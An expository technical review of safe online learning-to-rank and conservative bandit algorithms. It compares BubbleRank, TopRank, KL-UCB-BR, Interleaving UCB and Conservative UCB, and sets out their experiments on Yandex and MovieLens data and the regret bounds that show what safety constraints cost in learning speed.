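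An item could then rise from tenth place to first in three comparisons instead of nine. In the examination test, its first comparison would be with the item in seventh place, which users examine 90% of the time. If the last two positions have an examination probability of 1/32, this would take about 8,000 steps instead of 121,000, even with BubbleRank's threshold and a coin flip only every second step. But the learner could test only one pair at a time, and some users would see a poor item three places too high. Longer swaps might therefore lose more clicks when the base list is already good, but the pair-count rule does not require such a long wait for a good item at the bottom as BubbleRank imposes.

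## How large is the loss of speed in experiments?

The most direct measurement comes from the 2019 published version of the BubbleRank paper, which compared BubbleRank with TopRank, BatchRank and CascadeKL-UCB on simulated searches. BubbleRank lost fewer clicks than TopRank and BatchRank early in the run, but more by the end. The loss from the safety constraint therefore depends on how many times people search for the same query.

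### The Yandex comparison

Li and colleagues drew 100 frequent queries at random from a log of more than 30 million Yandex search sessions. They took ten results for each query, fitted three click models to the logged clicks and used these models to simulate users. The models were the cascade model, the position-based model and the dependent click model. In the dependent click model, a user who clicks on a result stops with a probability that depends on its position, and otherwise reads on. For this model, they count only the click after which the user stops, so they count at most one click per search.

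The base list for each query was the order that appeared most often in the log. Yandex personalises its results, so the log contains many orders for the same query. Li and colleagues assume that the most frequent order is what the production ranker would show without personalisation. They also tested a baseline that never changes this list. The algorithms could reorder all ten items, but only the first five positions counted towards regret. Each algorithm ran ten times per query, for 5 million steps each time.

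The violation counts in the table are averages over the first 100 steps, with standard errors of at most 1.24.

| Algorithm | Regret over 5 million steps | Violations: cascade | Violations: dependent click | Violations: position-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BubbleRank | Low early, then higher than TopRank and BatchRank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TopRank | High early, levels off in all three models | 84 | 71 | 57 |
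| BatchRank | High early, levels off in all three models | 83 | 72 | 60 |
| CascadeKL-UCB | Learns fast in two models, linear regret in the position-based model | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Fixed base list | Linear in all three models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues plot the regret on logarithmic axes. Neither their paper nor Li's thesis, which repeats the experiment, states when the curves cross or how many clicks each algorithm had lost by the end. The written results therefore rank the algorithms but don't show how much learning speed is lost to the safety constraint. On their conference poster, Li and colleagues conclude only that BubbleRank learns more slowly than TopRank but can eventually find the best order.

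### Why shuffling breaks the rule so often

Ten items form 45 pairs, and a random order misorders half of them on average, or 22.5. The rule allows five more misordered pairs than the base list has. If the base list has 12, the limit is 17, and 81% of all possible orders exceed it.

BatchRank's counts also give an estimate of how good the base lists were. In a run of 5 million steps, the algorithm's first stage lasts 247 steps, so its first 100 lists are all in random order. Its violation rates of 83%, 72% and 60% are about what base lists with 12, 14 and 16 misordered pairs would produce. The estimate is rough because the number of misordered pairs varies from query to query.

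All three simulations used the same base lists, and BatchRank shuffled them in the same way. Only the fitted attraction probabilities differed, which changed the pairs that counted as misordered. BatchRank's count was lower in the position-based model because the base lists are more disordered under that model, which makes the limit looser. The lower count doesn't mean that users saw better lists.

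The estimate also suggests that the base lists had roughly half to three quarters as many misordered pairs as randomly ordered lists. BubbleRank therefore had many pairs to reorder, which favours a faster learner in a long experiment.

TopRank's violation counts are close to BatchRank's because TopRank needs at least 37 informative clicks to separate even one pair in a run this long. CascadeKL-UCB does not shuffle, so it breaks the rule less often at first. In the position-based model, however, it can settle on a bad list, so its violations keep growing in proportion to the number of steps, and a count over the first 100 steps misses most of them.

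BubbleRank had no violations in the 5 million steps. This is expected, since the proof implies that even one violation across all 3,000 BubbleRank runs would be unlikely. The result is a useful check on the implementation, but it is weak evidence that BubbleRank would avoid violations with real users, who may not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

### The quality of the displayed lists

Li and colleagues also measured the quality of the lists by NDCG, calculated over the first five positions:

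DCG@5 = Σₖ α(item at position k) / log₂(k + 1), for k = 1, …, 5

NDCG@5 = DCG@5 of the displayed list / DCG@5 of the best list

The weights for the five positions are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, and the best list scores 1. The formula normally uses human relevance ratings, but the log does not have them for every result, so Li and colleagues use the fitted attraction probabilities instead.

The fixed base list scored well in all three click models but could be improved. BubbleRank started close to that score and never fell far below it, while TopRank and BatchRank started with very low scores. BubbleRank learned more slowly than the other two, but all three had similar scores after 5 million steps.

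NDCG adds the most information beyond regret in the cascade model, where a list with the right five items in reverse order has zero regret but a lower NDCG.

### How the price depends on the number of searches

The five-item example shows how the ranking of the algorithms can change over time. The table gives the clicks lost if every lead grew at its expected rate, starting from the base list (1,3,2,5,4), with both algorithms set for a million steps. The last column uses BubbleRank's swaps with TopRank's confidence threshold.

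| Searches so far | Fixed base list | TopRank | BubbleRank | BubbleRank, TopRank's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 74 | 55 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 99 | 110 | 74 |
| 5,000 | 400 | 123 | 391 | 178 |
| 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 123 | 1,100 | 178 |

TopRank loses 32 clicks in its first 80 searches, when it shuffles all five items, while BubbleRank loses about 9. TopRank then improves quickly, but BubbleRank stays ahead until about 850 searches. By the end of the run, BubbleRank has lost about nine times as many clicks as TopRank. If both algorithms were set for a run of only 1,000 searches, their thresholds would be lower and TopRank would overtake BubbleRank after roughly 500.

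For a query that rare, however, keeping the fixed base list gives even lower regret. BubbleRank's first experiments add more regret than they save, and it needs about 4,500 searches to catch up with the base list, while TopRank needs about 1,400. In this example, BubbleRank with its published threshold never has the lowest regret of the three, but it is the only one that both limits the harm to early users and improves the list.

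The 5-million-step horizon is very long for a search log. *Exploration of Unranked Items in Safe Online Learning to Re-Rank* uses a Yandex log with over 30 million sessions and over 20 million different queries. A query with 5 million searches would account for about one session in six. Most queries are so rare that an algorithm that learns each query separately, as all of these algorithms do, would learn very little about them. BubbleRank's higher final regret matters mainly for a small number of very popular queries, or for fixed menus and home pages that show the same few items to everyone.

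### How much a better starting list helps

The first version of the paper, from 2018, does include final totals, but for a different experiment. Li and colleagues ran BubbleRank for 10 million steps on 60 Yandex queries, using either a random base list or one that CascadeKL-UCB had learned in 20,000 steps. The learned list was good for most queries.

BubbleRank had higher regret than BatchRank when it started from a random list, but lower regret when it started from the learned one:

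| Click model | BubbleRank, learned base list | BatchRank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 541 | 1,475 | 63% lower |
| Position-based | 4,409 | 6,833 | 35% lower |

A safe learner with a good enough base list can therefore stay ahead of one that shuffles, even after 10 million steps. Part of the advantage comes from the 20,000 steps of learning used to produce that list, which BatchRank did not have. However, a site with a good production ranker has a similar head start.

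This experiment did not include TopRank. If TopRank had the same advantage over BatchRank as in the similar tests by Lattimore and colleagues, it would have lost roughly 490 clicks in the cascade model and 4,800 in the position-based model. BubbleRank with the learned list lost about the same number, so the safety constraint would have caused almost no additional loss.

These totals are also small per user. Even the highest, 6,833 clicks, is less than one lost click per 1,400 searches. Li and colleagues prepared the Yandex data using a method from Zoghi and colleagues, who point out that many lists for these queries are almost as good as the best one. A learner can therefore take millions of steps to find the exact best order while losing very little on each search. Early shuffling harms far fewer people, but each of them may see a much worse list.

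### What the comparison leaves open

It is hard to tell how much of the lost speed is due to the safety constraint, because BubbleRank's confidence threshold may have required about six times as much evidence as TopRank's. In the five-item example, giving BubbleRank TopRank's threshold reduces its loss over a million steps from about 1,100 clicks to 178, compared with 123 for TopRank. The point at which TopRank's regret falls below BubbleRank's moves from about 850 searches to about 1,800. With this threshold, BubbleRank would have the lowest regret of the three options for horizons between about 700 and 1,800 searches.

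If the base list were perfect, BubbleRank would lose about 460 clicks with its own threshold but only 74 with TopRank's. TopRank would lose 123, because it ignores the base list. So the choice of threshold alone can determine which algorithm loses fewer clicks. A fair test of the safety constraint would give both algorithms the same chance of a wrong decision and equally tight thresholds. The 2019 comparison measures the learning speed lost by using BubbleRank as a whole, which may be much more than the loss caused by the safety constraint.

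The experiments are also limited because they take the "true" order of the items from a fitted click model. The three models appear to give different numbers of misordered pairs for the same base lists, so at least two of them must be wrong about some items. The simulated users also follow their model exactly, whereas real users might click less after an irrelevant result, as Radlinski and Joachims observed, or behave differently on different days.

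The simulation has no direct measure of harm either. Every search is independent, so a user who sees a terrible list is just as likely to click next time. On a real site, that user might rephrase the query, lose trust in the results or switch to a competitor. A safety constraint should prevent these losses. Regret measures the clicks lost to BubbleRank's caution, but the experiment doesn't measure what users gain from it.

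All the queries are frequent ones from a single search engine, but Li and colleagues recommend re-ranking mainly for queries of intermediate frequency. On less common queries, the base lists might be worse, which would slow BubbleRank down, but a faster learner would also have fewer searches in which to gain an advantage. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

The items' attraction probabilities also stay fixed for all 5 million steps. This is unrealistic, as an example in Li's thesis shows. Before January 2020, most people who searched for "corona" wanted a brand of beer, and soon afterwards most wanted information about a virus. Neither BubbleRank nor TopRank could respond to such a change in pairs it had already settled. Preferences are also more likely to change before a slower learner finishes sorting the list. The thesis studies changing preferences in a separate chapter,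 with different algorithms and without a safety constraint.

### Later tests

A limited search, which covered work from 2025 and 2026, found no exact replication of the 2019 comparison and no test of BubbleRank on live users. The closest later experiment is in the 2023 paper *Exploration of Unranked Items in Safe Online Learning to Re-Rank*, which also uses simulated Yandex users but lets the algorithms bring in new items. BubbleRank again had no safety violations and higher regret than TopRank on average, but it had lower regret on a query whose base list was already the best one. Gauthier and colleagues tested TopRank on Yandex data in 2022 but did not include BubbleRank.

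More recent research on safe ranking has largely taken a different approach. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), a doctoral thesis, develops methods that learn from logged clicks before a new ranker goes live, and mentions safe online learning only as future work. It criticises safety guarantees as "conditional" when they depend on assumptions about user behaviour. Its method instead removes the incentive to move far from a trusted ranking. In simulations, this kept the rankings safe even when users clicked adversarially, while earlier safe methods failed.

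BubbleRank's guarantee is conditional in the same way, since clicks that consistently favour worse items would lead it to make wrong permanent swaps. Its temporary swaps are safer in this respect, because the limit on how far they move an item does not depend on clicks. Simulating users who break the click models' assumptions would show how much of BubbleRank's safety remains, and would not require a live site.

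## What does it cost to try items that are not yet in the list?

In the 2019 Yandex comparison, the learners only had to put ten known items in order. Real sites keep receiving new films, articles and products. A learner can find out how attractive a new item is only by displaying it, which takes a position from an item that users already like. Features such as genre or title can help, but *Exploration of Unranked Items in Safe Online Learning to Re-Rank*, by Shiino, Ariu and colleagues, warns that they become unreliable during a sudden craze for something new. Safe learners therefore introduce new items slowly, either only in the last position or only a few per list.

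Suppose the base list in the five-item example is already (1,2,3,4,5), which gets 1.90 expected clicks, and five new items arrive. Item A has an attraction probability of 0.8, and the other four have 0.05. The best list is now (1,A,2,3,4), which gets 2.22 expected clicks, so each step with the old list gets 0.32 fewer than it could. TopRank would shuffle all ten items. Its first lists would get 1.05 clicks on average, 45% fewer than the base list, but item A would have a lasting place on the list within about 200 steps.

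### Testing new items in the last position

Li and colleagues briefly describe how BubbleRank could handle new items, but leave the experiments to later work. In every second step, BubbleRank leaves the last item unpaired. The extended algorithm pairs it with a random item from outside the list, skipping any that it has already found to be worse. It displays one of the two, chosen by a coin flip, and counts the other as unclicked. The outside item permanently takes the last position once its lead passes the usual confidence threshold.

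As in BubbleRank's other comparisons, the coin flip cancels position bias. Only one of the two items can be clicked in a given step, so every click in that position is informative, and the better item's average gain per informative click equals the minimum that TopRank guarantees.

In a run of a million steps, item A would need about 365 informative clicks to replace item 5. Few users look at the last position, so only 9% of the tests between these two items produce a click, and BubbleRank would need about 4,100 tests. It runs one test every second step and divides them among five outside items, so the replacement would take about 41,000 steps. BubbleRank could not rule out the four weak items in that time, because each would need more than 130,000 tests.

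KL-UCB-BR, the algorithm that Shiino and colleagues propose, uses past clicks to choose which outside item to test. For each candidate, it calculates the share of informative clicks that the candidate has won against the current last item. It then computes an optimistic estimate of this share, using the same kind of formula as CascadeKL-UCB, and tests the candidate with the highest estimate. A candidate with no informative clicks gets the maximum estimate of 1, so KL-UCB-BR tries new items early. It tests items less often once they start losing to the last item.

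In the example, KL-UCB-BR would need only about 11 informative clicks on each weak item before it concentrated on item A. Item A would enter the list after about 14,000 steps, and the site would lose roughly 4,000 clicks in that time, compared with 13,000 under random selection.

The tests themselves lose very few clicks. Showing a weak item instead of item 5 loses 0.01 clicks, while leaving out item A loses 0.32 at every step. Nearly all of the lost clicks therefore come from the delay in adding item A, which even with KL-UCB-BR is about 70 times as long as with TopRank. Item A would also enter at the bottom of the list and need about 15,000 more steps to pass items 4 and 3.

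The search can slow further when the last item in the list changes, because KL-UCB-BR compares candidates only with the current last item. Any candidate it has not yet compared with the new last item goes back to an estimate of 1.

### A wider safety limit

The pair-count rule also needs a new definition, because a list can now be bad by leaving out good items. Shiino and colleagues count every misordered pair with at least one displayed item, and treat items outside the list as ranked below all the displayed ones. If V(R) is this count for a list R, L is the number of available items and R₀ is the initial list, the limit is

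V(Rₜ) ≤ V(R₀) + L − K/2

When every item is on the list, L equals K and the allowance is K/2, as before. The additional L − K covers the worst possible test in the last position, where the worst available item replaces one that is better than everything outside the list. The new item then ranks above L − K better ones. Neighbour swaps in the rest of the list account for the remaining K/2.

With five positions and ten items, the rule allows 7.5 more misordered pairs than the initial list has. Even if the initial list is perfect, the learner is allowed to put the eighth-best item on top, followed by the four best. If the initial list has none of the five best items, it has at least 25 misordered pairs out of 35. The limit is then at least 32.5, so almost every list satisfies the rule.

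Both safe algorithms are much more cautious than this, because they show a new item only in the last position until it has beaten the item there. Shiino and colleagues state that both algorithms stay within the limit with high probability, but they do not prove a regret bound for KL-UCB-BR.

### The Yandex test with hidden items

The 2023 experiment used the 100 most frequent queries in the Yandex data. For each query, Shiino and colleagues took the ten results that the search engine most often displayed. The first five formed the initial list, and the other five started outside it. The algorithms had to find the five most attractive of the ten and put them in order. Each algorithm ran 100 times per query, for 100,000 steps each time, with simulated users who followed either the position-based model or the cascade model.

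| Algorithm | Regret over all queries | Safety violations | Initial list already optimal | Initial list without the five best items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopRank and UniRank | Lowest, especially late in the run | Yes | Higher than the safe learners | Lower than the safe learners |
| KL-UCB-BR | Lower than BubbleRank | None | Lowest of the four late in the run | Lower than BubbleRank |
| BubbleRank with random outside items | Highest of the four | None | Lower than TopRank and UniRank | Highest of the four |

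All four algorithms had lower average regret than the fixed initial list. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no final totals, so the size of the differences is unclear.

The last two columns each describe a single query, and the results depend heavily on the initial list. When the list was already optimal, the learners could only lose clicks by experimenting, and the safe ones experimented less. KL-UCB-BR lost fewer clicks than BubbleRank late in the run because it stopped testing unattractive items from outside the list. When the initial list lacked the five best items, the safe learners' caution lost them many clicks, because they kept showing weaker items while good ones remained off the list.

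In the cascade model, BubbleRank did no better on this second query than the fixed list. Order does not affect expected clicks in that model, so a learner can improve only by bringing in better items. BubbleRank's random tests did not do this, while KL-UCB-BR found some of the good items and clearly reduced its regret. How a safe learner chooses which missing items to test can therefore determine whether it improves at all.

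The experiment probably underestimates how hard it is to handle really new items. It used only five outside items, which Yandex had already placed on its first page of results. A site with hundreds of new items would have more poor ones to sort through, and either algorithm could still test only one new item every second step.

### Replacing one item per list

Interleaving UCB, by Katariya and colleagues, also replaces only a few items at a time, but it chooses an unordered set of items. It follows the item-matching rule, usually in the strict form that allows one displayed item to be worse than the baseline item it is matched with. Position does not affect the reward, so the algorithm never has to test a new item in a position where few people would see it.

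The algorithm keeps two sets of K items. The candidate set contains the items with the highest optimistic estimates, so it includes promising items that few users have seen. The baseline set starts as the site's trusted selection. An outside item joins it only when its pessimistic estimate, the lower end of its confidence interval, is high enough to displace a current member. The baseline set therefore very probably improves over time.

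Interleaving UCB then shows K lists, each with one baseline item replaced by a candidate. If the baseline set is {P,Q,R} and the candidates are {X,Y,Z}, the lists are {X,Q,R}, {P,Y,R} and {P,Q,Z}. After three steps, the learner has feedback on all three candidates, although no user has seen more than one of them.

The learner has to improve the baseline set to reach the best selection. If it always mixed candidates into the site's original selection, which would be simpler, it would have to keep showing most of that selection forever, and regret would grow linearly unless the original items were all among the best.

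### Where the factor K − 1 comes from

Consider how often each set appears in one round of K lists. Every candidate appears once, and every baseline item appears K − 1 times. If "shortfall" means the difference in total value between the best K items and a given set, the expected regret in one round is

regret in one round = shortfall of the candidate set + (K − 1) · shortfall of the baseline set

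A learner without a safety constraint could show all the candidates in one list, and its only loss would be the gap between those candidates and the best items. Interleaving UCB needs K lists to get the same feedback, and it fills the remaining places in each list with baseline items, which may also fall short of the best.

The baseline set also adds regret because a good new item, even if it is already a candidate, stays out of the set until its confidence interval is narrow enough. According to the proof, this takes at most 6 log n/gap² observations, where the gap is the difference between that item and the best item that does not belong in the selection. With a gap of 0.1 and 500,000 steps, the limit is about 7,900 observations. A learner that tests one candidate per list of ten could need 79,000 steps to collect them.

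When the learner knows the values of the original baseline items, the bound is

regret after n steps ≤ (K − 1) · (24 · G_out + 12 · G_top) · log n + 12 · G_out · log n + c

G_out is the sum of 1/gap over the items outside the best selection, with each gap measured from the weakest of the K best items. G_top is the same sum over the K best items, with each gap measured from the strongest item outside the best selection. The remaining term, c, is of order KL√(log n), where L is the number of available items.

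The term 12 · G_out · log n bounds the loss from the candidates. The part multiplied by K − 1 comes from showing baseline items alongside them. Its coefficient is 24 because the baseline set's shortfall has two parts, the candidates' shortfall and the baseline set's lag behind the candidates, and the proof allows 12 · G_out for each.

The published 2019 version extends the analysis to looser rules. If the site allows a fraction ε of the displayed items to be worse than their partners, the learner needs only 1/ε lists to test every candidate, and the factor becomes 1/ε − 1. With ten positions, the factor is 9 when one item may be worse and 1 when five may be.

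### Tests on artificial items and films

Katariya and colleagues first tested how regret grows with the length of the list, K. They used K² artificial items, K of them equally good and the rest equally bad, and started with a baseline list of only bad items. When the learner replaced one item per list, regret over 100,000 steps grew almost exactly with the cube of K, so doubling K multiplied regret by about eight. When the learner replaced half of the items, regret grew roughly with the square of K, so doubling K multiplied it by only about four. Doubling K quadrupled the number of available items in both cases, so the remaining factor of two came from the stricter rule of replacing only one item per list.

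This is a more direct measure of how much the safety constraint slows learning than the comparison of BubbleRank with TopRank. The learner uses the same confidence intervals under both rules, so a difference in thresholds cannot explain the result.

The second test used film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset from a film recommendation site. The learner chose ten of 200 popular films over 500,000 steps. A film counted as attractive to a user who had rated it, and the initial baseline was the 11th to 20th most attractive films. In a variant, the learner had to choose one film from each of ten genres, and the initial baseline was the second most attractive film in each genre.

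Interleaving UCB never broke the strict rule in either task, while an unconstrained learner broke it thousands of times. When choosing from all 200 films, the strict rule led to almost twice as much regret as the rule that allowed half of the films to be worse. The factor in the bound rises from 1 to 9 between these two rules, so the actual increase in regret was much smaller than the theory allows. Under the looser rule, a learner given the values of the baseline films had nearly as little regret as the unconstrained one. Learners that estimated these values had more regret.

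The quality of the baseline probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. Filling nine places with fairly popular films loses little, but filling them with the worst available items loses as much as possible.

Interleaving UCB does not specify where on a page the new item should go. If the item took its partner's position, it would sometimes appear first, where every user would see it. Katariya and colleagues expect unbiased estimates to be hard to obtain when position affects clicks, although they may be possible in the cascade model. The algorithm's results therefore apply to choosing which items to show, and a ranked list would need further safeguards.

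### A price that no algorithm can avoid

The bound for Interleaving UCB does not show whether a better algorithm could avoid the extra factor. *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits* (Takemura, 2023) largely answers this question for the item-matching rule. If no displayed item may ever be worse than its partner, every algorithm has regret that grows linearly on at least one problem. The learner cannot know that a new item is good enough without showing it, and showing it might break the rule.

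If up to m of the K displayed items may be worse, Takemura proves that for any learner that follows the rule there is some problem on which

regret > (d − 1) · K / (103 · m · gap)

where d is the number of different kinds of items. The proof covers only strict rules, with m at most about K/13, so it does not apply directly to the film test, where m was 1 and K was 10. It also requires the gap to be large enough for the length of the run. Within that range, Takemura's own algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. A price proportional to K/m is therefore nearly unavoidable under this rule, whereas nobody has proved a comparable result for BubbleRank's limit on misordered pairs.

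Takemura's algorithm also handles items and baselines that change at every step, as on a news site. It uses features to apply what it learns about one item to similar ones, and it prioritizes the items whose estimates are most uncertain. In a 2023 test on book ratings with 1,000 rounds, it had lower regret than both Interleaving UCB and unconstrained learners. A version of Interleaving UCB that used the same features had similar regret to Takemura's algorithm but followed the safety rule less reliably. Features can therefore considerably reduce how much the safety rule slows learning, provided that they predict what users like.

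### How much optimism does a new item deserve?

Both KL-UCB-BR and Interleaving UCB start by assuming that an unseen item may be excellent. Recent work suggests that this can waste many displays when most new items are poor. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that picks one thumbnail image to advertise a game. A common default is to assume that a new thumbnail will succeed half the time on average, which is far above the usual rate. The system updates its estimates only every few hours, so a weak thumbnail can be shown many times before the system uses its first results.

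Their method instead sets the chance that a new thumbnail beats the current best one in the algorithm's random draws. In a simulation where the existing options succeeded 5% to 9% of the time and the new one 1%, setting this chance to 1% produced 9.5% more reward than the default. Such caution would help less in a test where the new option was good. In a 20-day live experiment, the method raised the main success measure by up to 0.20%. However, the existing system discarded all its past data whenever a new thumbnail arrived, so part of the improvement may come from keeping that data.

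Another way to limit the harm is to show new items only to suitable users. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a live experiment in which a filter chose those users. The system displayed new items 20% less often, yet the number of items it could recommend grew by 10%, and users were more satisfied with the new items they saw. The ranking learners above cannot make this choice because they treat all users alike.

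Too much caution can also keep new items from being recommended. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) trained a recommender on logged data and required it to earn at least 95% of the existing system's reward. In a simulation with 800 known and 200 new films, the recommender always met this requirement, but it hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the existing system was worse than random. The logs contained no evidence about the new films, so the safety check counted no reward from them.

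Kiyohara and colleagues then updated the recommender several times and let later versions use the margin by which earlier ones had stayed above the safety limit. In a test based on labelling documents, with an existing system of medium quality, the share of new items rose from 3.2% with one version to 6.7% with five, while the reward fell from 10% to 1% above the existing system's. When the existing system was nearly optimal, the share rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and the five-version method broke the safety limit in 2 of 30 runs.

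## What does safety cost when losses may be averaged over time?

Like the tests by Kiyohara and colleagues, conservative bandits let a learner draw on a safety margin it has built up, but they recalculate the margin in every round. Wu and colleagues introduced them in 2016 for learners that have a trusted default action and choose one action at a time, such as which landing page a website shows. Lin and Moothedath also use the name "conservative" for learners that follow the per-round rule, but the bandits of Wu and colleagues follow the cumulative constraint. Under this constraint, safety adds a loss to the learner's regret rather than multiplying the regret. The added loss is small in long runs unless the site tolerates hardly any shortfall.

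### Saving up for a test

Let μ₀ be the expected reward of the default action and ε the site's tolerance, as before. The budget after t rounds is

budget = Σₛ μ(action in round s) − (1 − ε) · μ₀ · t, for s = 1, …, t

The budget must never fall below zero. The learner usually knows μ₀ from long experience, but it doesn't know the expected rewards of the alternatives, so it can't calculate the budget exactly. The algorithm Conservative UCB uses a pessimistic estimate instead:

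1. It calculates a confidence interval for the expected reward of each alternative.
2. It picks the action whose interval has the highest upper end, as an ordinary UCB learner would.
3. It calculates what the budget would be after playing this action, valuing every alternative, including in past rounds, at the lower end of its current interval.
4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the action. Otherwise it plays the default.

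Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and the tolerance is 10%, so the floor is 0.45. Each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested action might earn nothing and use up 0.45, so Conservative UCB plays the default nine times before it tests an alternative in round 10. Even if the test goes well, the pessimistic budget is then back at zero, because one observation gives almost no information about an action's average. The algorithm then plays the default for nine more rounds.

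In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, the default earned 0.5 on average, the best of four alternatives earned 0.6 and the other three earned 0.4. If every action's observed average matched its expected value, Conservative UCB would test an alternative only once every ten rounds for about the first 1,300 rounds. By then it would have tried the best action 48 times, and the lower end of that action's confidence interval would rise above zero. This would raise the value credited to all 48 earlier tries, so the budget would recover faster from then on. After about 4,500 rounds, Conservative UCB would no longer need the default.

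The table shows the results after 10,000 rounds, calculated in the same way with the tighter of the paper's two confidence formulas.

| Learner | Default rounds | Reward lost compared with the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays the default | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Conservative UCB, 10% tolerance | 3,400 | 500 |
| UCB without a safety rule | 0 | 180 |

Most of the additional loss is due to uncertainty about the alternatives. The four alternatives earn 0.45 on average, exactly the floor, so a learner could have tested them in equal shares from the start with almost no risk to the budget. Conservative UCB starts without this information, so it plays 3,400 default rounds to guard against the possibility that the alternatives are much worse.

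### Why saving everything first is worse

A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays only the default until the budget covers the most that an unconstrained learner could lose in the whole run, and then switches to that learner. If this worst-case loss is R, building the budget takes about R/(εμ₀) rounds. Each of these rounds may lose a fixed amount compared with the best action, so the method multiplies regret by about 1/(εμ₀), which is 20 in the example.

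R is also large because it grows roughly with the square root of the run's length. Wu and colleagues give its order but not its constant. With a constant of 1, BudgetFirst would need to play the default for about 13,500 rounds in the example, so a run of 10,000 rounds would end before BudgetFirst learned anything. In a run of a million rounds, it would play the default about 162,000 times before its first test, while Conservative UCB would play it about 4,400 times in total.

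The regret of Conservative UCB over n rounds is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(εμ₀)

Here K is the number of alternative actions, not the length of a list, and L is a factor that grows at most logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of an ordinary UCB learner, and the second is the regret added by the safety constraint. Over a long run the first term is much larger, so the safety constraint accounts for a shrinking share of the regret.

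Conservative UCB does better because it builds up only enough budget to cover the possible loss from the next test. BudgetFirst builds up enough in advance for a whole run of losses, although a learner soon plays good actions in most rounds. Once the lower end of an action's interval is above the floor, playing that action adds to the pessimistic budget, and the learner can use that budget for further tests without returning to the default.

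Two variations make little difference to this result. If μ₀ is unknown, the learner must also estimate the default's reward, but this only raises a constant in the bound from 6 to 7. The learner could also fall back on the action with the highest lower bound instead of always using the default. Wu and colleagues recommend this in practice but expect it to improve regret by at most a constant factor. It would not help in the example, because the best action would need about 1,800 tries before its lower bound passed 0.5, and the learner stops needing a fallback after about 650.

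### When the cost is low

The cost of safety depends on how many default rounds the learner needs and how much each one loses. A more detailed version of the bound reflects both. Let Δ₀ be the gap between the best action and the default, and Δᵢ the gap between the best action and alternative i. The main part of the safety cost is then at most

(6L/(εμ₀)) · Σᵢ Δ₀ / max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ)

A clearly bad alternative has a large Δᵢ and adds little to the sum, because the learner needs few tests to reject it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the safety constraint slows learning only a little when the default is close to optimal and most alternatives are much worse.

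For example, suppose the default earned 0.59 instead of 0.5, and the three weak alternatives earned 0.1 instead of 0.4. Conservative UCB would still play the default about 2,300 times, but each of these rounds would lose only 0.01. The total loss from safety would be about 23, compared with 340 in the original example. The formula allows a loss of nearly 2,000, because its term for the best alternative equals 1 however good the default is. It therefore understates how much a good default reduces the loss from safety.

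A strict tolerance has the opposite effect. If the tolerance in the original example were 1% instead of 10%, each default round would add only 0.005 to the budget. Conservative UCB would need about 46,000 default rounds, far more than the 10,000 in the run, so it would stay close to the default throughout.

### A lower bound with a small constant

Wu and colleagues also prove that every algorithm that obeys the rule suffers a loss of this order on some problem. Suppose all K alternatives are worse than the default by a small gap g. To rule out that one of them is actually better by g, a learner has to try each one at least 1/(4g²) times, which loses K/(4g) in total. The rule allows a total loss of εμ₀n, and these tests would use all of it if g equals K/(4εμ₀n). A learner that obeys the rule must therefore test some alternative too rarely. If that alternative is actually better than the default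 by g, the learner may miss out on g in most rounds, which adds up to an amount of order K/(εμ₀).

The theorem states that on some problem the regret is at least the larger of

K/((16e + 8)εμ₀) and √(Kn)/√(16e + 8)

The constant 16e + 8 is about 51. With four alternatives, a default reward of 0.5 and a tolerance of 10%, the safety term in the guarantee is a loss of only 1.6. The term from ordinary learning is 28 over 10,000 rounds. The safety term is larger than this only if the tolerance is below about 0.6%.

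In the simulated example, the upper bound on the safety cost is about 5,400, while the expected-value calculation gives 340. Conservative UCB is therefore nearly optimal in how its worst-case cost grows with K and 1/(εμ₀), as Wu and colleagues say, but the theorems allow a wide range for its actual size.

The lower bound assumes only that the learner meets the floor at the end of the run, so checking the budget less often, as Garcelon and colleagues propose, can't improve the worst-case order of regret. It may still help a great deal on ordinary problems. The 2016 simulations by Wu and colleagues included Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that aims to meet the floor only in the last round. It had low regret because it could explore early, but it violated the safety constraint in the early rounds.

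In the same simulations, with about 4,000 runs per setting, the regret of Conservative UCB rose as the tolerance became stricter. With a tolerance of 10%, its average regret per round eventually came close to that of unconstrained UCB. Having to learn the default's reward, rather than knowing it in advance, made only a small difference, as expected from the theory.

### Rewards without a stable average

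So far, each action has had a fixed expected reward. Wu and colleagues also study adversarial rewards, where the alternatives' rewards may change from round to round in the worst possible way. Confidence intervals are useless here, so the learner adds up the rewards it has received. It follows a standard adversarial algorithm when even a reward of zero would keep it within the budget, and otherwise plays the default, whose reward is fixed.

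This keeps the budget above zero with certainty, but the safety term in the proven regret bound rises to order KL²/(εμ₀)². In the example, that term exceeds 90 million, while a run of 10,000 rounds can earn a total reward of at most 10,000. The bound becomes informative only in extremely long runs. Wu and colleagues don't know whether the larger term comes from their algorithm, a loose proof or the problem itself.

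### Less pessimistic accounting

Later algorithms reduce the loss added by the safety constraint by estimating the budget more accurately. Kazerouni and colleagues study actions described by features, so testing one action also provides information about similar ones. They prove that the added loss stays below a constant however long the run is, and present this as an improvement on Wu and colleagues, whose bound keeps growing. The difference is smaller than it sounds. With a fixed probability of failure, L can grow as slowly as log log n. If the failure probability shrinks like 1/n, a common choice, the constant from Kazerouni and colleagues also grows with the length of the run.

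Garcelon and colleagues estimate the learner's past earnings from the total reward it has received, minus a margin for luck. Conservative UCB uses a separate margin for each action, which is more cautious than necessary because the actions are unlikely to have all been lucky. If a learner has tested four actions equally often, the four separate margins add up to about twice the margin needed for their total.

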